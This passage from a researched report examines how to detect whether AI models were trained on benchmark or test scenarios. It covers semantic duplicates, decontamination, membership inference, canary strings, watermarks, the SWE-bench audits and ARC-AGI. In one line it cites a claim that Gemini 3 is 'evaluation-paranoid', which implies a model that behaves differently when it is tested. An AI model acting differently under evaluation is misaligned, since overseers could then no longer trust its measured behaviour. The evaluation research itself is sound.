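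False positives could instead make the CodeForces figure too high. Each problem had about 500 candidates, and one wrong acceptance counts the problem as contaminated. This hardly matters for MBPP, because about 40% of the candidates were duplicates. For CodeForces, the study reports 1,150 confirmed pairs, or roughly 0.5% of the candidates. A sample of 190 hand labels is too small to rule out a 0.5% error rate.

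The figures also depend on a generous standard of similarity. In 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 43% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the problem statements differed and only the algorithm was the same. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any part of a binary string. Its duplicate asks for the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both if each 0 is counted as +1 and each 1 as −1. Someone who regards spotting that conversion as generalization could reasonably call the exercise new. The second judge was also told to apply a looser standard than the study's definition, namely whether the training problem gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem.

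The exact duplicates are harder to dispute. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores, an error the team has since fixed. The model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage of training, which Spiesberger and colleagues attribute largely to the duplicates. But the model failed on two thirds of the puzzles even after training on about half of them, so exposure to a scenario does not guarantee success in it.

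Spiesberger and colleagues then applied published decontamination methods to the semantic duplicates they had confirmed.

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Full pipeline for Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Full pipeline for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
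| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single method removed more than about 6.5%. The test was somewhat unfair, because the Olmo team had already decontaminated the corpus, so the remaining duplicates were likely ones that such filters miss. But a developer's statement that it decontaminated its data is clearly weak evidence that the data contains no semantic duplicates.

### Whether duplicates improve performance

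Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether duplicates matter by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and then testing it on both halves. They used ZebraLogic, MBPP and murder mysteries from MuSR, which generates each story from a tree of logical facts. They made semantic duplicates of a mystery by writing a new story from the same tree, or from one with small changes that did not affect the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step solutions for the training examples. Each benchmark had a control, a related benchmark meant to show whether the model had improved more generally.

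The table gives accuracy in per cent. For MuSR and ZebraLogic, it shows one of several kinds of semantic duplicate.

| Fine-tuning data | Duplicated half | Held-out half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR: exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates (new story, same tree) | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic: none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic: exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
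| ZebraLogic: semantic duplicates (paraphrased) | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP: none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP: exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Fine-tuning on training items that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates made little difference, so similarity of topic alone does not explain the gain. The quality of the solutions also mattered. Fine-tuning on exact duplicates raised MuSR accuracy to 87.1% with Claude Opus 4.5 as the teacher, but only to 82.5% with GPT-4.1 mini.

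The model improved on the held-out half of the mysteries because the fine-tuning data contained duplicates of the other mysteries, even though a search would have found no duplicates of the held-out ones. A search to establish novelty should therefore cover other scenarios from the same source as well as the scenario itself, especially if one template or program generated them all.

Spiesberger and colleagues call these gains "shallow generalization" because they extended to the rest of the benchmark but mostly not to the controls. The evidence that they didn't extend to the controls is weak. MuSR's control was TrueDetective, detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, where random guessing would score about 24%. A model scoring near chance may show no improvement even if its reasoning has improved. ZebraLogic's control was science questions, not logic puzzles, and semantic duplicates barely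 helped on ZebraLogic itself. On MBPP, which had the most suitable control, semantic duplicates raised the control score by almost 12 points.

The researchers also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. About 40% of the MBPP candidates in the top 0.1% by similarity were duplicates, which implies 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples for each test item (0.4 × 0.001). They mixed duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries into 10,000 ordinary examples at this rate and fine-tuned three models for ten passes through the data. Accuracy on the held-out mysteries was higher than in models fine-tuned on clean data, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. For Olmo 3 there was no difference after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model got worse. The rate was realistic only for exercises as common as MBPP's, since the search had found no natural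 duplicates of MuSR.

All of these models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that the largest developers train on much more text, including text they deliberately rephrase with AI, so the rate of duplication in their data may be higher. They also warn that the study does not debunk language models, since contaminated scores can still reflect real abilities.

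### What an empty search shows

Finding a duplicate can refute a novelty claim, but finding none is weaker evidence, especially if the search covered only a sample. Suppose that 100 semantic duplicates of a scenario are scattered at random through a corpus. The search samples 1% of the corpus, and the judge recognizes 70% of the duplicates it reads. Each duplicate then has a chance of 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 of turning up, and the chance that none of them does is

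(1 − 0.007)^100 ≈ 0.495.

If the corpus contains 100 duplicates, the search finds none of them about half the time. Someone who started out thinking 100 duplicates and no duplicates were equally likely should therefore raise the probability of no duplicates from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.495), or 67%, after an empty search. With about 430 duplicates in the corpus, the chance of an empty result would fall to 5%.

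This calculation is optimistic in three ways. It assumes that the embedding search passes every sampled duplicate to the judge. It also assumes that the duplicates are scattered. If all 100 are on one web page, a 1% sample of pages will miss them 99% of the time. Finally, it assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, but a judge that cannot recognize a particular kind of reformulation will miss it every time, however much of the corpus is sampled.

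Spiesberger and colleagues write at one point that Olmo 3's corpus contains no natural semantic duplicates of MuSR. Their search supports this for the post-training data, which they covered completely, but provides much weaker evidence for the 99% of the pretraining data that they did not sample.

### Searching a whole corpus

Searching all the training data removes the sampling problem. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) embedded the complete pretraining corpora of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models whose training data is public. This took about 8,000 GPU hours and produced about 20 terabytes of files. Once the index was built, analysing a whole benchmark took only about 1.5 GPU hours.

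One study searched the training data for the models' outputs rather than for scenarios. It defined an output's semantic novelty as 1 minus its cosine similarity to the nearest document in the corpus. It retrieved the 100 nearest chunks for each output, then used a second, more precise model to compare passages of 50 to 500 tokens. Since even human text from outside the corpus resembles something in it, the study divided each similarity score by the median score of comparable human text. A score of 1 means that an output is as close to the training data as new human writing is, and a higher score means that it is less novel.

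When SmolLM continued a passage of human text, its median score was about 1, and SmolLM2's was slightly higher. Without a passage to continue, both models produced text closer to the training data. Among correct answers to benchmark questions, math solutions were closer to the training data than answers to general questions, presumably because there are few ways to write a correct solution. The clearest pattern, especially in SmolLM2, was that models fine-tuned to follow instructions gave more novel answers than the models they started from.

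The index behind that last result covered only the pretraining data, so an output learned from the fine-tuning data could look new. When asked how many people were in its family, one of the fine-tuned models replied that as an AI it had no personal experiences. The answer scored 0.52, which counts as very novel, though Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning explicitly teaches such replies.

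An output can also be novel because it is wrong. Davydov and colleagues kept only correct answers to exclude errors, but their own example suggests that the filter missed some. They asked SmolLM2 what happens to someone who swallows gum. Before instruction tuning, it answered that swallowing gum is not harmful, which scored 4.88. After tuning, it warned that gum can block the digestive system, which scored 0.51. The study counts both answers as correct, although the benchmark's reference answer is that the gum passes through.

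The scores are better for comparing models than for judging single cases. Davydov and colleagues describe them as relative indicators, and changing the human reference text reversed the ranking of two models. A new answer also doesn't show that the scenario was new, because a model can answer a very common question in words nobody has used before.

### Tracing an output to its sources

Tracing tools also start from the output, but they try to find the particular documents behind it. The simplest kind looks for verbatim matches. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for earlier OLMo models across their full training data, which is 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest model. Its index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows. The tool looks up a passage by checking the middle of the list, keeping the half where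 the passage belongs, and repeating, which takes about 40 steps instead of trillions.

For each position in the model's answer, the tool finds the longest passage starting there that also appears in the training data. It keeps the passages that are longest and contain the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents containing each one, and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

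In one case, an OLMo model solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics contest, and the tool found a line of its working word for word in the post-training data. The line was the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The match proves that this step was in the training data, but not that the problem was, or that the model learned the step from that document. Liu and colleagues caution against reading the matches as causes. The tool also has the usual weakness of string matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the tool did well on code snippets of 7 tokens but poorly on snippets longer than 15 tokens once someone had renamed the variables.

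Influence functions aim at causes. They estimate how a model's output would change if developers removed one document from the training data and trained the model again. The influence of a training document z on an answer q is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L is the model's prediction error, or loss, and the gradient ∇L describes how that loss responds to a small change in each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. The influence is large if the weight changes that reduce the loss on z also reduce it on q. For a large language model H is far too big to compute, so researchers approximate it.

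In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two Cohere models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The models had 7 and 35 billion parameters. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Documents that influenced one calculation tended to influence others of the same type, and the most influential documents often showed how to do the calculation in formulas or code.

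This suggests that the models had learned procedures and were not looking up answers, which is the kind of evidence needed to support a claim of generalization. But the evidence depends on influence functions finding the right documents. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction. When only the model trained with those sentences had learned the fact or construction, the paper checked whether influence functions pointed to those sentences. For one grammatical construction, up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences were the right kind. For facts, the best result was 35%, though many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, such as those that mentioned Paris but not France.

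The same experiment showed how hard it is to remove a fact from the training data. A model trained on Wikipedia learned roughly 660 of the facts that its data supported. Sindlinger and colleagues then trained a second model without the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact, and without many that mentioned only one half. The second model got 261 of these facts wrong and the rest right. Either the filter had missed some sentences, or the model could infer the answers from indirect evidence. A search for direct statements would not distinguish these two explanations.

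Repetition also makes it harder to identify which documents influenced the model. If a corpus contains 100 duplicates of a scenario, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each can have little influence even if together they explain the model's success. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK, a leading attribution method, recovered about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, it recovered less than 10%, and almost none when the data also included irrelevant documents worded like the question.

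Part of the reason is that standard methods average over all the tokens in a document, although only a few state the fact. The usual loss also gives almost no weight to tokens that the model already predicts with confidence, which may be the ones that state the fact. Changing the loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens improved recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points. These results come from small fine-tuning sets and may not hold for a full pretraining corpus.

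A tracing tool can supply candidate documents that a search for the scenario missed, and a person can then read them. If the tool returns nothing relevant, that is poor evidence that the scenario was new.

### What developers have to disclose

All of these methods require access to the training data, or at least a large part of it. Developers can search their own data, but most developers of deployed systems do not publish it, and disclosure laws do not require them to.

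The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. It covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Providers have to name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer domains. For licensed data, user data and AI-generated data, general descriptions are mostly enough. Providers give the size of the training data in three very broad ranges and do not have to disclose individual works or the exact mix of sources.

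An outsider could use such a summary to show that exposure was plausible. If a listed website discusses the scenario, the model may well have trained on that discussion, though the provider may have filtered out the page. The summary cannot show that a scenario was absent, because providers may omit 90% of the scraped domains. The notice recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain.

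Compliance also started slowly. The obligation to publish a summary has applied to new models since August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report finding only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider.

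California's Assembly Bill 2013, passed in 2024 and in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, the kinds of data they contain, when the developer collected the data, and the number of data points, which can be given as a general range. A developer can meet these requirements without identifying individual documents. Under either law, an outsider who wants to know whether a closed model has trained on a particular scenario still has to find out from the model's behaviour.

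## Testing for prior exposure when the training data is closed

*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of October 2024, none of the ten top language models on one leaderboard had disclosed its training data. For such models, outsiders have to rely on exposure tests, which use a model's behaviour to infer whether it was trained on given material. Most of these tests check for traces of particular wording, so they tend to miss semantic duplicates, which have the same content in different words.

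### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether one particular text was in the training data. The simplest version has three steps.

1. Run the text through the model and record the probability p that the model gave to each token t_i, given the tokens before it.
2. Compute the average loss, L = −(1/n) Σ log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1}).
3. Guess that the text was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold.

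A model's loss on a text is the average negative natural log of the probabilities it gave the tokens. For four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is 0.83. A low loss may mean that the model was trained on the text, or only that the text is simple or repetitive. Researchers have tried many ways to correct for this. Zlib divides the loss by the compressed size of the text. Min-K% averages only over the least likely tokens, on the theory that unfamiliar text contains more tokens with very low probability. Other methods compare the loss with the loss on a copy of the text with some words swapped, or with another model's loss on the same text.

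The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a test scores a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on Pythia, a family of open models trained on shuffled data in a known order. It compared texts used in training before a given checkpoint with texts used after it, so the two groups differed only in whether the model at that checkpoint had trained on them. The AUROC lay between 0.487 and 0.513 for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and no method did significantly better than chance.

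Chen, Han and Miyao (2025), in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, ran 5,760 experiments for most methods, varying the subject, text length and model size. Most AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.52. A few were much higher, but the best threshold changed with the subject and model size, so a tester could not simply reuse an open model's threshold on a closed one.

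A stronger method trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this with over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The AUROC stayed below 0.7 when the target model had gone through its data once, as is common in pretraining. For one small model, going through half the data twice raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.74. An outsider could hardly use this method on a closed model, because it requires training similar models on similar data.

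The most recent results are a little more encouraging. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, an open model family, after matching the two groups of texts by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best methods, including Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, reached an average AUROC of 0.68. But on grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, the better methods averaged about 0.9, and on the largest OLMo 3 model they came close to 1. Fu and colleagues found near-chance results for pretraining data, but an AUROC of 0.99 for one medical dataset used in fine-tuning. Membership inference may therefore detect exposure to a curated set of exercises late in training, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model has trained on a particular web page.

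### Differences that have nothing to do with training

Earlier studies had reported AUROCs of around 0.8, often because their two groups of texts came from different periods. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark for membership inference, compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023. Wang and colleagues recount that a simple word-counting classifier, with no access to a language model, identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging only 5% of the newer ones. This was far better than the best membership test on the same benchmark. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that a test can succeed on such data just by detecting whether a text dates from before or after 2023.

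Differences in topic cause the same problem. The test appeared to work well when Fu and colleagues took the training texts from an easily predicted subject and the other texts from a harder one, but it did worse than chance when they reversed the subjects. Shi and colleagues found that dropping their careful matching could change a method's AUROC by up to 0.42. On one collection of mathematical web pages, it raised the plain loss test's score by 0.29 and lowered Zlib's by 0.31.

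Even random assignment may not prevent false positives. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled one author's blog posts, fine-tuned a model on some of them, and divided the rest into two groups. Dataset inference, which pools membership scores over many texts, wrongly identified one of the two unused groups as training data, with p-values of 0.002 or less. This was probably because each post had its own topic and vocabulary, and the researchers had taken several passages from each. They propose generating synthetic texts for the comparison and correcting for the remaining differences in style.

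Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better matching cannot fully solve the problem. Measuring a test's false positive rate requires knowing how the model would have behaved if it had not trained on the text. Nobody outside the company can find this out for a closed model, because it would mean training the model again without the text.

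A model that trained on no part of the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to the real text than to a version with a hero called Leo Osborne, because the web is full of reviews, fan fiction and news about Harry Potter. This would be a false positive in a copyright case, but it is still useful evidence when testing for novelty, since descriptions of a scenario also count as exposure.

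### The ordering test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whole datasets with a guaranteed false positive rate. The test relies on the fact that the order of questions in a benchmark is usually arbitrary. A model that has not trained on the benchmark should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders, but a model that has trained on the file may have memorized part of the sequence.

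The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the dataset. The test also assumes that the dataset is exchangeable, meaning every order of its items was equally likely.

1. Join the items in their published order and compute the log-probability that the model gives to the whole sequence.
2. Shuffle the items at random m times, and compute the log-probability of each shuffled sequence.
3. Count the shuffled sequences that the model finds more probable than the original, and compute

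p = (count + 1) / (m + 1).

If the original ranks above all 99 shuffles, p is 0.01. Under the null hypothesis, the original is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so the probability of a p-value of 0.01 or less is at most 1%. This holds for any model, and checking it doesn't require training a second one.

With 99 shuffles, however, p cannot fall below 0.01. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the dataset into blocks and shuffle the items within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the original order, and they use a t-test to check whether the mean difference is above zero. This version can produce tiny p-values, though its guarantee is only approximate for a finite number of blocks.

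To see how often the test detects real exposure, the researchers trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. The p-values were below 10⁻¹⁰ for the test sets that appeared ten or more times, but ranged from 0.16 to 0.48 for the three that appeared once, so the test missed all three. Detection became reliable at about four copies. They then examined several public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and found little evidence of contamination.

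The test needs log-probabilities, which not every provider makes available, and a dataset whose order is arbitrary. Numbered questions would break the guarantee, because any model assigns a higher probability to 1, 2, 3 than to 2, 3, 1. The test detects only exposure to the dataset in its published order, so it would miss a model that had trained on every question separately. A single scenario has no order, so the test can help only if the scenario belongs to a published collection.

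### Comparing old and new items

Another approach needs only the model's answers. A tester changes the numbers in a maths problem, reorders the options of a multiple-choice question, or writes new problems of the same kind. If the model does much better on the originals, it may have memorized their answers.

In an early case, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4's results on Codeforces programming problems were free of contamination, according to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024). An outside test then found that the model solved 10 out of 10 problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

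A model could also score lower on the new problems than on the originals because the new ones are harder. One way to check is to test an older model that can't have trained on either set. It should score about the same on both if they are equally hard. With small samples, the gap could also be due to chance. If a model gets 90 of 100 original problems right and 80 of 100 new ones, the 10-point gap has a standard error of 5 points, so it is only borderline evidence of exposure.

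Finding no gap is even weaker evidence. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of the MuSR murder mysteries, its accuracy rose about equally on both halves. Someone who used the second half as the "new" items would have found almost no gap, even though the model had trained on every "old" item.

### Marker strings and watermarks

Dataset creators can make exposure easier to prove by planting a marker, often called a canary string, before they publish. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. After a model comes out, the site computes the model's loss on the real number and on the alternatives. If the site chose the number at random from a set of N candidates, and the number carries no information that could affect other web pages, then the probability that it ranks among the k lowest losses by chance is at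 most k/N. With a billion candidates, the probability that it ranks among the 1,000 lowest losses by chance is at most one in a million.

BIG-bench includes a long random marker string so that developers can filter the benchmark out of their training data. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are among the models that can reproduce it. The string is too long and random to guess, so these models must have trained on text that contained it.

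However, that text may not have included any test questions. The string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation, and other benchmarks have copied it into their own markers. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. But Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company filters its data by searching for the benchmark questions themselves, not the string. A model trained on such data could reproduce the string without having seen any of the questions. A model could also have seen the questions but not the string, if someone copied the questions to another site without the marker.

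Other methods put the marker into the test items. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) rephrases the questions with a hidden statistical preference for certain words. A model that trains on the questions picks up this preference. The method could detect exposure that had raised a model's score on a version of MMLU by 5 points, with a one-in-a-million probability of error.

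*DyePack* (2025) adds trigger phrases to some items and pairs them with answers chosen at random. If a clean model has a 10% chance of giving each planted answer, its chance of giving at least seven out of eight is

8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁷.

These guarantees hold only if their assumptions do. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) examined an earlier test called STAMP, which assumes that a clean model assigns the same average probability to public and private rephrasings of the same question. If that assumption fails, STAMP's real false positive rate could exceed its stated one.

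All of these methods also require someone to plant the marker before training. A situation that arises in deployment doesn't have one.

### Prompting for verbatim recall

A tester can also ask the model to reproduce the material, for example by giving it the first half of a text and asking for the rest. It is strong evidence of exposure if the model reproduces a long passage that is hard to guess and doesn't follow from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues mention 50 tokens as a typical minimum length.

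Successful recall can be strong evidence that a model has seen a text, as OpenAI found with a popular coding benchmark, but failure to recall it is much weaker evidence that the text was new. Fu and colleagues cite several studies in which models needed repeated exposure to a text before they could reproduce it. In the OLMo 2 experiments, two prompting methods had an average AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing.

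### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its changes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and selected 500 to form SWE-bench Verified, which developers then widely used to measure progress.

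OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

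OpenAI then had GPT-5 probe three models about each task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the original human fix and the tests. It had up to 15 turns to elicit task-specific information from the other model, and could adjust its strategy after each one. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not disclosed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

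All three models recalled details of some tasks. The published examples are not equally strong, though.

GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix that stops a login function early if the username or the password is missing. The prompt had mentioned the missing username, but not the password. Gemini received only a task ID and produced the problem description, the corrected pattern for usernames and the exact line numbers of the change, which it could hardly have guessed. Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. But the fix deleted those lines, so they had been in the public code before the fix, and the prompt had described the change. Claude's output therefore proves exposure to the project's code, but not necessarily to the solution.

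OpenAI concluded that all the frontier models it tested had trained on at least some of the problems or solutions. It did not publish how many tasks were contaminated, so we can't tell from the audit how much exposure raised the scores.

The second problem was the tests. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description left open. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and another 5.1% had other faults.

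These flaws increase the advantage of prior exposure. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%) are flawed, and the best models were already scoring 80.9%. To score much higher, a model would have to pass tests that reject many correct solutions, which is much easier if it has memorized the original fix.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Its probes had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of the 731 public tasks, which found problems with the benchmark's validity that were separate from contamination. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then reviewed tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and classified 200 as broken. Human engineers classified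 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it has retracted its recommendation.

Some of the tests were too strict, but others were so lenient that incomplete solutions could pass. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, since the sound tasks could contribute at most 70 points. Passing a broken task may be weak evidence of the model's ability, even if the task was new to it.

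### Positive and negative results

Exposure tests are much better at proving that a model trained on something than at proving that it didn't. Suppose that a tester considers exposure and no exposure equally likely. The test has a power of 30%, meaning that it detects 30% of real exposures, and a false positive rate of 5%. After a negative result, the probability of exposure is

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.42.

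The negative result has lowered the probability of prior exposure only from 50% to about 42%. A positive result would have raised it to 86%, which is substantial but not proof. If the false positive rate were one in a million, as for a good marker string, a positive result would leave practically no doubt, but a negative result would still leave a probability of 41%. For a negative result to lower the probability to 5%, the original test would need a power of 95%.

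Testers rarely know the power of a test on a closed model, but they can estimate it by running the test on material that the model almost certainly trained on, such as old and widely copied web pages. If the test misses much of this material, its failure to detect the scenario is weak evidence that the scenario was new. Even if the test detects all of this material, its power may be far lower for a text that appeared only once in the training data.

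Combining tests helps if they fail in different cases. If five independent tests with the same error rates were all negative, the probability of exposure would fall to about 18%. But most exposure tests depend on the system having memorized exact wording, so all five may miss the same paraphrase.

### Cryptographic proofs of training data

A developer could in principle prove what it trained a model on without publishing the data. Before training, it computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every training item. It then combines the hashes into a single fingerprint of the whole dataset, which it publishes. If the developer later changed an item, the dataset's fingerprint would no longer match the published one. After training, the developer supplies a proof that the stated procedure, applied to this dataset, produces the model's weights. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without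 revealing the data or the weights.

Researchers have built such proofs for small networks, but they require far more computation than the training itself, and no developer appears to have produced one for the full training of a large language model. In a scheme that needs less computation, the developer saves the model at regular intervals, and an auditor with access to the data reruns randomly chosen stretches of training and compares the results. This could expose a large undeclared dataset, but it would not reliably detect a single document. If the auditor reruns 5% of the training and the document appeared in only one stretch, the check will miss it 95% of the time.

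Cryptography can also prove that a particular item is absent from a list. If the developer sorts the hashes before publishing the combined fingerprint, it can reveal the two adjacent hashes that the item's hash would fall between. But this rules out only exact copies, because changing one comma produces a completely different hash. To show that a scenario was absent, the developer would have to prove that the list was complete and that a search for semantic duplicates had covered all of it. Even then, the proof would show only that the search had found nothing, so no existing cryptographic proof can show that a scenario was absent from a large language model's training data.

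## Designing scenarios that the system cannot have seen

Searching the training data or probing the model can reveal that the model has seen a scenario, but neither can prove that it hasn't. Test designers can instead build a scenario that the training data could not have contained, or train a model on data that leaves the scenario out. Both can work well, though they usually guarantee something narrower than "nothing like this was in the training data".

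### Events after the training cut-off

The simplest design uses something that happened after the model's training ended, such as a contest held last week. For example, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol beat one of the randomized daily challenges in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cut-off.

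If the cut-off is right, the model had not trained on any player's account of the finished game. But the first Slay the Spire came out years earlier, players have written a lot about it, and the sequel keeps its basic rules. Only the particular challenge and whatever the sequel added were new to the model.

The stated cut-off date can also be misleading. Developers often give a cut-off for pretraining only, while fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may use newer material. They may also update a model without changing its name. A tester can be sure that a model was not trained on an event only if the event happened after the developer froze the weights. For a fixed version, that is no later than its release. Even then, a model with web search can read about the event during the test.

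A recent date is also weak evidence that the content is new. A programming problem written today may require the same algorithm as hundreds of older problems. People discuss a scheduled event, such as an election, for years before it happens.

### Private tasks and ARC-AGI

A designer can also write tasks and keep them secret. The best-known benchmark of this kind is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People wrote all the tasks, each with its own rule, and solving them requires no language or specialist knowledge.

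The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. The foundation uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which carries some risk of leakage because it has to send the tasks to the companies' servers. It keeps the private set for a competition in which entrants submit systems that run offline. Those tasks never leave the organizers' control, so the private set is "theoretically free from leakage".

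Keeping tasks secret prevents outsiders from checking whether they are sound or how much they resemble public ones. OpenAI could find the flaws in SWE-bench Verified only because it had access to the tasks and their tests.

Keeping test tasks secret also protects only those tasks, because a system can still train on others of the same type. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of the first ARC-AGI benchmark, and 87.5% with much more computation. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability" but also said that OpenAI had trained it on the benchmark's public training set. This type of puzzle was therefore not new to o3, although the hidden tasks may well have been.

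A year later the foundation found a sign of exposure in another model. ARC-AGI's files store each colour as a digit, and its graphics show 3 as green and 6 as magenta. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless included the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

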